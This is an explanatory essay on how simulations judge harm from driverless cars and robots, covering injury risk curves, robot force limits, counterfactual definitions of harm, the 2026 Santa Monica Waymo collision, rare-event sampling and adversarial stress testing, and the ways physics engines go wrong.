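The journal version also reports that experts estimated the impact speed in 149 of the 202 crashes by running reconstruction software at different speeds until the simulated pedestrian hit the car where the real one had left marks. The function that predicts injuries from simulated speeds therefore depends partly on simulation itself.

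Researchers get different curves from different data. A common definition of a safe impact speed is one with a 10 per cent risk of serious injury. Monfort and Mueller put it at 24 km/h for American pedestrians. Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022), in *Safe speeds*, got 29 km/h from German crashes, and *Target setting for high severity collisions*, which Waymo hosts on its site, got 34 km/h, also from German data. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk at 34 km/h is 22 per cent. The choice of curve can therefore determine whether a check passes or blocks an action. Monfort and Mueller attribute most of the gap between their curve and the German one to taller American vehicles, so the engineer should at least pick a curve from the country where the car will drive.

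### Robots that touch people

Makers of robots that work beside people use limits instead of probabilities. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for installed industrial robot systems, incorporated these limits.

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe with slowly rising force against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, who reported when it began to hurt. The limits mark the onset of pain, which takes much less force than breaking a bone. The force limit for the chest is 140 newtons when the robot traps someone against a surface, and twice that for a brief blow from which the person can recoil. The specification does not allow a higher limit for brief blows to the head.

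To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body region as a spring. The highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region, and μ combines the two masses: 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot). For the chest, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's mass counts as 40 kg. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the limit is 280/√200,000 ≈ 0.63 metres per second. A simulator can check this at every step.

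Volunteers can report pain, but researchers can't seriously injure them, so this method can't give the probability of a serious injury. That hardly matters for a factory robot, because an employer can require that contact never hurts, but a car in traffic couldn't meet that standard. The volunteers were all adults, so the robot limits, like the pedestrian curve, aren't based on data from children.

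### Worse than what?

A person who is predicted to be injured might have been hurt anyway, so judging whether the action harmed her requires comparing it with an alternative. Doing nothing works as the alternative for a parked robot, but for a moving car it means continuing at the same speed, which makes almost any braking look good. Comparing with the best available action is stricter, but the result depends on which actions the engineer listed. Regulators and car makers often compare with a careful human driver, and then have to specify what such a driver does.

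Two groups have written definitions of harm that make these choices explicit. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, require a default action. The harm is the amount by which the person ends up worse off than under the default in the same circumstances, or zero if she is no worse off:

harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

Here U is the value of the outcome to her. If the default could have turned out in several ways, the formula averages over them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could normally count on. An action harms her if she ends up below that level and the action caused her to be worse off than she would have been under some alternative.

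The definitions can give different results for Winfield's robot, which drove into a person's path to keep her out of a hole. Suppose her outcome is worth 0 if she is unhurt, −4 if the robot bumps her and −10 if she falls. Suppose also that the robot could have stopped her by calling out, which the original robot couldn't do, but it bumps her instead.

| Definition | Default | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
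| Richens and colleagues | Standing still (she falls) | No harm |
| Richens and colleagues | Calling out (she is unhurt) | Harm of 4 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Utility of 0 | Harm, because calling out was better |
| Beckers and colleagues | Utility of −4 | No harm, because she isn't below the level |

Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition takes the worst case over all possible default actions and therefore counts harmless actions as harmful. The verdict under their own definition also changes with the default, as the top two rows show. Neither definition specifies which default an engineer should use, and most real disputes are about that choice.

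Both definitions can distinguish between actions that injure the same number of people. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, holding course would injure 20 pedestrians. Braking injures 10 of those 20 and nobody else. Swerving saves all 20 but injures 10 people whom the car would otherwise have missed. Braking and swerving each injure 10 people, but if holding course is the default, only swerving counts as harming anyone. To detect this difference, an engineer has to simulate each encounter twice, changing only the car's action, which is called counterfactual simulation.

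### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

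Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that its "peer-reviewed model" predicted a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. For an average adult, Monfort and Mueller's formula puts the risk of serious injury at 3 per cent at the lower speed and 9 per cent at the higher. The girl was too young for the formula, so these figures show only that the risk was lower at the lower speed, not by how much.

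A small difference in when braking starts can account for the gap between 6 and 14 mph. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres and slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the extra 2.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. Waymo is therefore claiming, in effect, that its car began braking about 0.3 seconds before an attentive person would have. This is plausible for a computer that monitors the road continuously, but the result depends on exactly when the simulated human driver reacts.

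### Waymo's simulated humans

Waymo didn't name the model. The most likely candidate is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which the company had used for years. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe it as an always-attentive driver, which doesn't exist in the human population. They rejected a fixed reaction time because people respond at different speeds to different situations. Instead, the model uses data from real crashes and near-crashes to set the response time according to how the conflict unfolds. A separate component then brakes or steers.

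Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested the NIEON model on 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent. NIEON represents a driver who is never drunk or distracted, so beating it is a harder test than beating the average driver, but a difference of two crashes in 16 is small.

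The model gives its simulated human driver the Waymo car's own speed and position from before the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to separate collision avoidance, meaning the emergency response, from conflict avoidance, meaning everything a driver does to stay out of emergencies, such as managing blocked views. This matters a great deal for Santa Monica because, if NIEON produced the 14 mph figure, its simulated human was already driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school when the girl appeared.

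Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a more ambitious model, the Reference Driver, in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). It is based on a neuroscience theory that people act to minimise surprise. At each step the simulated driver estimates another vehicle's position from its apparent size and how fast that size grows. The model then simulates many paths the vehicle might take, favouring those that obey traffic rules. Surprise builds up as the current plan looks worse, and the driver picks a new plan when surprise crosses a threshold.

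In one run, the car ahead starts braking. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to build up enough surprise to react, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake pedal. The total delay is 1.4 seconds, several times the 0.3 seconds that separate 6 mph from 14 mph.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations and then tested it on a third, where another car pulls out at a junction. Its median reaction times were within about 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. When an oncoming car drifted straight at the driver, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs. Having it evaluate ten times as many plans cut this to 52 per cent. These results are good evidence that the model captures how people behave in such conflicts, including how they fail. But all three situations involve another vehicle, and none involves a child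 on foot.

Waymo (2026) says that the Reference Driver, unlike NIEON, can also represent a driver who anticipates trouble and avoids the conflict altogether. That would make it a better tool for analyzing the Santa Monica crash, but the journal accepted the paper in May, more than three months after Waymo's statement about the crash. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use.

### Would a careful driver have been going slower?

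Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless-car safety, argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful and competent driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, asked Waymo to release its video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues more generally that calling a crash unavoidable means little if a careful driver would have responded to the risk earlier.

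Slowing down slightly beforehand helps as much as a computer's faster reactions. Suppose the attentive human needs one second to start braking. If that driver hit the girl at 14 mph, she must have appeared 8.9 metres ahead. With the same reaction time and brakes, a driver approaching at 15 mph would have hit her at about 8 mph, and one approaching at 12 mph would have stopped 1.5 metres short.

In Waymo's favour, its car was travelling well below the 25 mph limit at impact. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and a driver who sees children climbing out of cars has reason to keep driving slowly after the zone ends. The official accounts also differ about the scene. In the regulator's opening document, the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB, drawing on video, describes cars queuing at a stop sign.

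Waymo and its critics compare the car with different human drivers. Waymo uses a driver who reacts at 17 mph, and by that standard the car did no harm. Koopman uses one who would have been driving more slowly, in which case the car may have done harm. Even if Waymo's simulation is entirely correct, it doesn't resolve Koopman's objection, because it assumes the human would also have been driving at 17 mph.

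The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 3,067 vehicles on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, as well as speed limits and the car's behaviour after the impact. The NTSB was still investigating in early September 2026 and had not determined the probable cause.

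### Harms with an impact speed of zero

The injury calculation starts from contact, so it predicts no injury unless the vehicle or robot touches someone. If the Waymo car had stopped ten centimetres from the girl, her predicted injury would have been zero, however frightened she was. It would also be zero for a cyclist who swerved away from a robot and fell.

AIS scores also poorly reflect injuries that last or appear late. They grade the injuries doctors recorded, so a concussion that nobody noticed on the day may never enter the data. Lübbe, Jeppsson and colleagues mention an alternative measure used in road-safety targets, which counts injuries that leave at least 1 per cent permanent disability. A risk function fitted to that measure could rank two collisions differently from one fitted to AIS scores.

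A stationary vehicle can hurt people it never comes near. In December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut. If an ambulance had been stuck behind one of them, the harm to the patient would have depended on how many minutes it was delayed. A simulation of the car and its surroundings would have missed that harm, because the car was standing still and touching nobody.

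## Choosing which situations to simulate

After the Santa Monica crash, engineers knew to simulate a child stepping out between queuing cars near a school. Before release, they have to choose the situations themselves or use a program to choose them, and a test can expose failures only in the situations it includes. Developers of driverless cars get these situations from six main sources.

| Source | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
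|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Failures in everyday traffic | Rare events, and how others would react to a change |
| Crash records | Situations in which people have crashed | Crashes that only a machine would cause |
| Scenarios written by experts | Failures in known kinds of conflict | Combinations nobody wrote down |
| Random sampling | How often common failures happen | Rare failures, unless there are a great many runs |
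| Search for failures | Rare failures | How often they happen, unless the search keeps track of probabilities |
| Scenes from a world model | Failures in sights the fleet has never recorded | How likely the scene is |

### Replaying recorded drives

A company's own recordings are cheap and realistic, since everything in them happened. Engineers put a new version of the software into a recorded scene and see how it responds. A simple replay becomes unrealistic when the new version drives differently from the original car, because the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths.

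Suppose the original car was travelling at 10 metres per second, with another car 12 metres behind it at the same speed. The new version detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops after 2 seconds and 10 metres. The original car didn't brake, so the following car didn't either, and in the replay it hits the stationary car at full speed 0.2 seconds later. A real driver who took one second to react and then braked equally hard would have stopped 2 metres short. The collision is a false alarm, and an engineer who trusts the replay may undo a sensible change.

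Replay can also hide a collision. Suppose the original car began to pull out of a side street, and a driver on the main road slowed to let it in. The new version waits two seconds longer. In the replay, the other driver still slows even though the car hasn't moved, and the new version pulls safely into the gap. On a real road, she would have had no reason to slow, so there would have been no gap.

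Camera images have a similar problem when a simulator rebuilds a recorded scene in three dimensions and shows it from the simulated car's position. According to Waymo (2026), the images break down when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured the view from there.

The usual remedy is to simulate traffic that reacts. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a model on recorded vehicle paths to learn how drivers respond to one another. They argue that simulated traffic must produce the right mix of dangerous events at the right rates, which is a much harder standard to meet than making each car look plausible.

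### Crash records and written scenarios

Most recorded driving is uneventful. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. Rebuilding a segment in a simulator or on a test track is expensive, so they chose only 118. A random draw of 118 would contain 0.19 crashes on average, and about 83 per cent of such draws would contain none. They instead selected cases from across the range of recorded conditions, including the extremes, and then weighted them so that together they match the original mix.

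The filters Qian and colleagues applied first also limit what the tests can find. They dropped segments with an average speed of 5 mph or less, which would exclude a car moving slowly through a crowd outside a school. They also left out single-vehicle crashes, partly because the radar had no other vehicle to measure and partly because they attribute most such crashes to human errors such as distraction. A driverless car can't be distracted by a phone, but it could still mistake a wall for open road, and these tests would not reveal that failure.

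Crash records in general are biased towards human mistakes. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends them for testing a car against established failure modes. They are suitable for that, but those failure modes were established while people were driving.

Experts can write scenarios for conflicts that the records underrepresent. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 14 scenarios and reduced each to a few adjustable numbers. When another car cuts in, for instance, the numbers are its relative speed and the gap it leaves, with realistic values taken from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They then graded each case by how hard the car being tested would have to brake, compared with what human drivers do, and left out cases that no human in the data could have handled.

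Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in 79 per cent of tests. An expert who had written only the crosswalk scenario would have seen no collisions with pedestrians. Even the full set covers types of crash that made up only 63.3 per cent of those reported in the surrounding Michigan county in 2021.

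### The arithmetic of rare harm

With random sampling, engineers don't have to think of each scene individually. They estimate how common different traffic conditions are, draw thousands of situations in those proportions, simulate them and count the injuries. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones.

If harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Engineers should therefore expect to see no harm in 1,000 runs, whether or not the system can cause it.

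They can still work out what a clean result rules out. Let p be the harm rate and N the number of runs, all clean. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is very close to p = 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 1,000, thirty times the true rate in the example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs.

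*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to real roads. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

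Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet of a hundred cars that really does cause 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show it, which would take some 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing the injury rate takes less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles without any injury would establish that the fleet's rate is no worse than the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

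Waymo reported a total of nearly 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Even if no crash over that distance had been fatal, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the rate for human drivers. A substantial change to the software also weakens the case for counting earlier miles.

Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones, but the same arithmetic applies. Davis and Marcus give the example of someone standing under a scaffold with a tool precariously balanced on it. She simulates the tool's fall several times, it misses her in every run, and she wrongly concludes that she is safe. If the tool has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting her, fifty simulated falls will all miss about 78 per cent of the time. After fifty misses, the upper bound on the chance of a hit, at 95 per cent confidence, is still about 6 per cent, a risk few people would accept.

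More runs would help her only if she knew how the tool was balanced. Davis and Marcus distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance, and doubt that probabilities always make sense for ignorance. If she guesses that the tool is a light spanner when it is a heavy drill resting on its cable, a million simulated falls will give her a very precise answer for the wrong tool. The 3/N bound has the same weakness, because it applies to the population of situations the program samples, which may differ from the population of situations on the road.

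Drawing each detail independently makes the problem worse. Davis and Marcus point out that a program that generates random nuts and random bolts separately will never produce a pair that fits. Cars in traffic also have to fit together, so a program that draws each car's position and speed independently of the others will produce many overlapping cars and hardly any orderly queues outside a school.

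### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Importance sampling gets round some of this by generating dangerous events far more often than they occur and then giving each one less weight. The weight is

w = P/q

where P is the event's natural probability and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose a car ahead swerves into the lane in 1 run out of 10,000. Engineers change the generator so that this happens in 1 run out of 10. Each run with a swerve then gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or 1/1,000. About 100 of every 1,000 runs will include a swerve. If the tested car crashes in 30 of those 100 runs and in none of the others, the estimated crash rate is 30 × 1/1,000 ÷ 1,000, which is 3 in 100,000. Without importance sampling, engineers would need about a million runs to get 30 crashes.

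The correction works only if the test can produce every kind of crash that the natural traffic model can produce. An event with zero probability in the test (q = 0) never appears there, so reweighting can't account for it.

The natural probability matters just as much. Suppose engineers build their traffic model from recordings in which no child ever runs out between queuing cars, and the model gives that event a probability of zero. They then force the event into 100 of 1,000 runs, and the car hits the child in 20 of them. Each of those 100 runs is weighted by the event's natural probability, P, divided by its simulated probability, q, which gives 0 ÷ 0.1 = 0. The engineers have learned something valuable, that the car can fail in this situation, but the 20 collisions add nothing to the estimated crash rate. Changing q won't fix the estimate, so the engineers have to correct P.

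### Programs that look for failures

A search program goes further by adjusting its choices according to what has caused the car problems so far. One influential method from the 2010s is adaptive stress testing. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how a program called the solver controls the car's surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements. At each step, the simulator carries out the solver's choice, lets the tested system respond, and returns how likely the choice was and whether a failure has occurred. The solver uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely chain of events that leads to a failure. Engineers can use the method on a system whose inner workings they can't inspect.

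Researchers used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that their results became part of the case for certifying the system.

However, rewarding likely choices can teach a solver to make only those choices and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) observed for a simulated road crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. A search that finds no failures may therefore reflect the solver's limits more than the car's safety. Designers had usually given the solver a hint, such as a reward for bringing the pedestrian closer to the car. Koren and Kochenderfer found failures without the hint by using an exploration algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance.

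Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but isn't designed to estimate the overall crash rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines search with importance sampling to do both.

One method starts with simulated traffic based on recordings of human drivers. Every tenth of a second, each surrounding vehicle has 33 options: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking. The recordings determine how likely each option is. Unless it is modified, this traffic behaves naturally and hardly ever causes a crash.

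A second component estimates how close the current situation is to a crash, looking about one second ahead. While the danger is negligible, traffic behaves naturally. When the situation becomes critical, the program picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and a neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre. If the network assigns 50 per cent to a cut-in that real drivers would make 1 time in 1,000, the cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. A crash that follows two such cut-ins therefore has a weight of 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004.

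The network learns which probabilities to set from the rewards it receives in training. A run without a crash receives zero, and a run with a crash receives a penalty that grows with the weight of the crash. A heavy weight means that the test produces this crash too rarely compared with natural traffic, so a single occurrence would throw the estimate off. Training on these penalties teaches the network to produce such crashes more often. Feng and colleagues show that this reward directly reduces the random error in the estimated crash rate.

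Training on every moment of every run would fail because almost all of them are uneventful. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem at more length. To avoid this problem, Feng and colleagues delete the uncritical moments and join up the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. They tested this on a simpler task, in which a network steered the eight nearest vehicles to cause as many crashes as possible. Deleting uncritical moments removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. The network trained on the remainder learned the task, while an otherwise identical one trained on everything made no progress.

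On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests of 400 metres each with natural traffic. With traffic trained to be adversarial, it took about 91,000, or roughly 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about 1 in 310 of the adversarial tests but only 1 in 6.3 million of the natural ones, so quoting the adversarial figure without its weights would overstate the car's crash rate by a factor of about 20,000.

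Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result that the natural traffic model would give. This doesn't show that the model matches real roads. The model covers mainly two of the six layers that engineers use to describe a driving scene, the road's shape and the moving objects. It leaves out weather, for example, so a crash that requires black ice has zero probability in it.

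### Search methods in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues, from the same Michigan group, have since extended the approach to a simulated town that has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights.

In the natural version of this traffic, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of real crash data from Michigan, and the mix of crash types was similar. In the adversarial version, the driving program Autoware had a weighted crash rate of about 3 per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. Autoware also stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts during the tests, a fault its developers then fixed.

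The match with Michigan's data is good evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically around human drivers, but weaker evidence that they would react realistically to Autoware, which overreacted to most of the cars that cut in front of it. Drivers behind such a car may behave in ways the recordings don't contain.

Other researchers use generative models. Kochenderfer co-wrote a 2025 paper on finding failures with diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic examples step by step. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies importance sampling to commercial vehicles. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises older searches for varying only a few hand-picked variables, like the speed and gap of a cut-in. Its search changes the complete paths of the surrounding vehicles.

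This freedom makes it hard to generate scenes that are dangerous but also possible, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) identifies as the central difficulty in this field. The easiest way to cause a crash is to have a lorry swerve head-on into the car from two metres away, but engineers learn nothing from that. *Evaluation as Evolution* therefore penalises the search in proportion to how far its traffic departs from normal traffic. A strong penalty keeps the scenes believable but may rule out the odd behaviour that causes real crashes.

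Language models can also write dangerous scenes from their knowledge of traffic. *SPHINX* (2026) discusses two such systems, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, and argues that varied, plausible scenes aren't enough. It recommends starting from evidence of how the particular driving program fails and generating scenes that target those failures. This should find more failures per run, but it focuses testing on weaknesses already observed.

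### The Waymo World Model

On 6 February 2026, two weeks after the Santa Monica crash, Waymo announced a world model that generates whole driving scenes. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) confirms the date. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce its own cars' sensor readings, including those from cameras and from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

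Because Genie 3 learned from general video, it can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

Engineers can steer the model in three ways. They can specify how the car drives, and the scene responds when the car departs from its recorded route. Waymo uses this to check, for instance, whether its car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can also set the layout, including the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Finally, they can type a description to change the weather or time of day, or to create a scene from scratch. The model also converts ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's sensors would have picked up there.

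Waymo presents video clips and lidar scenes that viewers can rotate as evidence of accuracy. It describes them as highly realistic, but its announcement includes no measurements to support this. It doesn't report how far the generated lidar distances are from real ones, or whether the driving software makes the same decisions in a generated copy of a scene as it did on the road. It also gives no error rate for the behaviour of generated pedestrians and drivers. Waymo may have such figures internally, but without them outsiders can judge only how the scenes look, which is a poor guide to whether the physics is right.

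Wang and colleagues add that a world model's value for testing a system depends on how independent it is of that system. Genie 3's training on videos from outside Waymo should help, since a simulator built only from Waymo's recordings would have the same gaps as software trained on them. Waymo doesn't say how much training data its driving software and its world model share.

The generated scenes also come without probabilities. If the car hits the elephant, engineers have found a fault they can fix, but they can't weight the crash by its likelihood, because nobody knows how often elephants walk down a street in Phoenix. The same problem applies to the billions of miles that Waymo says its software drives in virtual worlds. Three billion miles without a death, drawn at random from realistic traffic, would put the upper bound at 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, a tenth of the human rate.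 Miles that engineers chose for their difficulty or generated from text prompts don't support any such figure until someone works out how often each situation occurs on real roads.

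## Why a realistic picture can rest on wrong physics

Waymo's generated floods and elephants look convincing, but so do the car crashes in films and video games. Film-makers and game designers simulate physics to produce motion that looks right, while a safety check needs the motion that would really happen. Davis and Marcus warn that non-experts easily assume some off-the-shelf program can already handle almost any physical situation. In practice, a few seconds of realistic disaster footage can take several person-days of work, and an accurate scientific computation of a complex scene can take several person-months.

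A game often has only a sixtieth of a second to compute each picture. Its physics engine, the part of the program that moves the objects, keeps up by taking shortcuts. In *Mind Games*, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues describe several shortcuts that have no scientific basis but are fast and produce natural-looking motion. They suspect that the human mind predicts motion in much the same way. If they are right, people will tend to overlook the mistakes that game engines make.

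### Shortcuts that look fine on screen

An engine usually stores two shapes for each object, a detailed one for drawing and a simpler one, such as a box, for calculating how the object moves. Suppose a robot leaves an L-shaped steel bracket on a shelf, with 13 centimetres of it sticking out past the edge. The bracket is 30 centimetres high and 30 wide, both arms are 10 centimetres thick, and the upright arm is on the outer side. The bracket's centre of mass is 11 centimetres from its outer side, which is beyond the edge, so the bracket falls. The centre of a 30-centimetre box is 15 centimetres from the outer side, above the shelf, so a simulator that uses the box predicts that the bracket will stay put. According to Ullman and colleagues, babies younger than about a year make the same mistake with L-shaped blocks.

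Engines also save time by freezing slow objects. If an object's speed stays below a threshold for enough steps, the engine sets the speed to zero and stops calculating the object's motion until something hits it or disturbs its support. Suppose a robot stands a thin two-metre panel on its edge, tilted a tenth of a degree from vertical. Half a second later, the top of the panel is moving at 1.7 centimetres per second. An engine that freezes anything slower than 5 centimetres per second for half a second would leave the panel leaning indefinitely. A real panel would hit the floor, or a person in its way, in about three seconds.

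Simulated contact can also look natural when the force is wrong or missing. Some engines put a spring between two overlapping objects, while others push them apart until they no longer overlap. A check against the force limits for robots needs a force in newtons, which pushing objects apart doesn't provide. A spring does, but the force is accurate only if the spring has the right stiffness. Programmers often prefer softer springs, because stiff ones need very short time steps. In the earlier example of a robot hitting someone's chest, the force reached the 280-newton limit at 0.63 metres per second. With a quarter of the stiffness, the simulated force at that speed is only 140 newtons, and speeds of up to 1.25 metres per second would pass the check. At 1.25 metres per second, the force on a real chest would be about 560 newtons, twice the limit.

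Designers also distort physics on purpose. *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, by O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, describes games that adjust how falling objects bounce to keep them off the paths that characters need. In a safety test, the same adjustment would keep debris away from where people walk.

### Two errors from the time step

A simulator can miss a collision if its time step is too long, as in Davis and Marcus's example of one compact disc falling onto another. Each disc is 1.2 millimetres thick, so the two overlap for only 2.4 millimetres of the fall, or about half a millisecond. A game that calculates 60 steps per second moves the falling disc about 7.5 centimetres per step, so it would detect the collision in only about 3 per cent of drops.

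Suppose a kitchen robot sweeps a blade 2 millimetres thick sideways at 2 metres per second, and a finger 15 millimetres thick is in the way. The blade and finger overlap for 8.5 milliseconds. At 60 steps per second, the steps are 16.7 milliseconds apart, so the simulator would miss the contact about half the time.

Some engines avoid this by calculating the moment of the next collision directly, which Davis and Marcus describe as extremely difficult in general. For rotating rigid objects, nobody knows whether there is a method guaranteed to produce an answer.

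Their second example is a pendulum. For small swings, the simplest method updates the angle θ and its rate of change v like this:

θ(t+Δ) = θ(t) + Δ·v(t)

v(t+Δ) = v(t) − Δ·(g/L)·θ(t)

Here L is the pendulum's length and Δ is the time step. The pendulum's energy is proportional to v² + (g/L)·θ². Putting the new values into that expression shows that every step multiplies the energy by

1 + (g/L)·Δ²

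This is always greater than one, so the pendulum keeps gaining energy from nowhere. With a length of 1 metre and a step of 0.01 seconds, the factor is only 1.00098, but a full swing there and back takes about 200 steps. The maximum angle therefore grows by about 10 per cent per swing:

| Full swings | Maximum angle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0° |
| 1 | 11.0° |
| 5 | 16° |
| 10 | 27° |

After about a minute, the simulated pendulum goes over the top and begins to rotate. Shortening the time step to a thousandth of a second slows the growth to about 1 per cent per swing but doesn't stop it.

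A small change to the method stops the energy from growing. If the program updates the speed first and uses the new speed to update the angle, the energy only fluctuates slightly. But the changed method puts the simulated falling ball as far ahead of a real one as the original method put it behind.

A programmer who only needs a believable picture might instead add friction until the pendulum looks calm. In a simulation of a crane, the same added friction could make a swinging load stop short of a worker whom the real load would hit.

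Davis and Marcus note that many basic methods of simulating liquids steadily lose fluid. If a simulator lost 0.1 per cent of the liquid at each of 60 steps per second, 45 per cent of a spilled pan of soup would vanish within ten seconds. Viewers might not notice, but the simulator would underestimate how much soup reached someone's lap.

### Accepted engines can disagree

In 2007, Boeing and Bräunl tested seven physics engines, including Bullet and the Open Dynamics Engine, according to a later study by Hummel and colleagues. Boeing and Bräunl examined how well the engines calculated motion, handled materials and joints, and detected collisions. Davis and Marcus report that all seven gave obviously wrong answers to some simple problems with solid objects. For example, every engine predicted that three spheres would stack if they fell exactly on top of one another.

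The prediction is mathematically correct, because nothing pushes a perfectly centred sphere to either side, but no real stack is perfectly centred. If a ball 10 centimetres across sits on a fixed ball of the same size and is free to roll off, a sideways error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to a centimetre in about 1.2 seconds. Engineers can expose this false stability by repeating the simulation with small random changes to the starting positions.

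In 2012, Boeing and Bräunl used three simulation engines to simulate a submarine robot following a wall. The engines predicted three radically different paths, although all three used "valid and accepted fluid simulation methods". The robot steers by its distance from the wall, so a small difference in the simulated water changes the next steering command, which can push the paths further apart. At most one path can be right, but comparing them doesn't reveal which. Even if the engines had agreed, they could all have shared the same error.

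A small error in the coefficient of friction can completely change a simulation's outcome. A box on a 17-degree ramp slides if the coefficient is below 0.306. If an engineer enters 0.32, the simulated box stays still. If the true value is 0.29, the real box slides down a five-metre ramp and reaches the bottom at 1.2 metres per second. Nothing in the animation of the stationary box shows how close it was to sliding.

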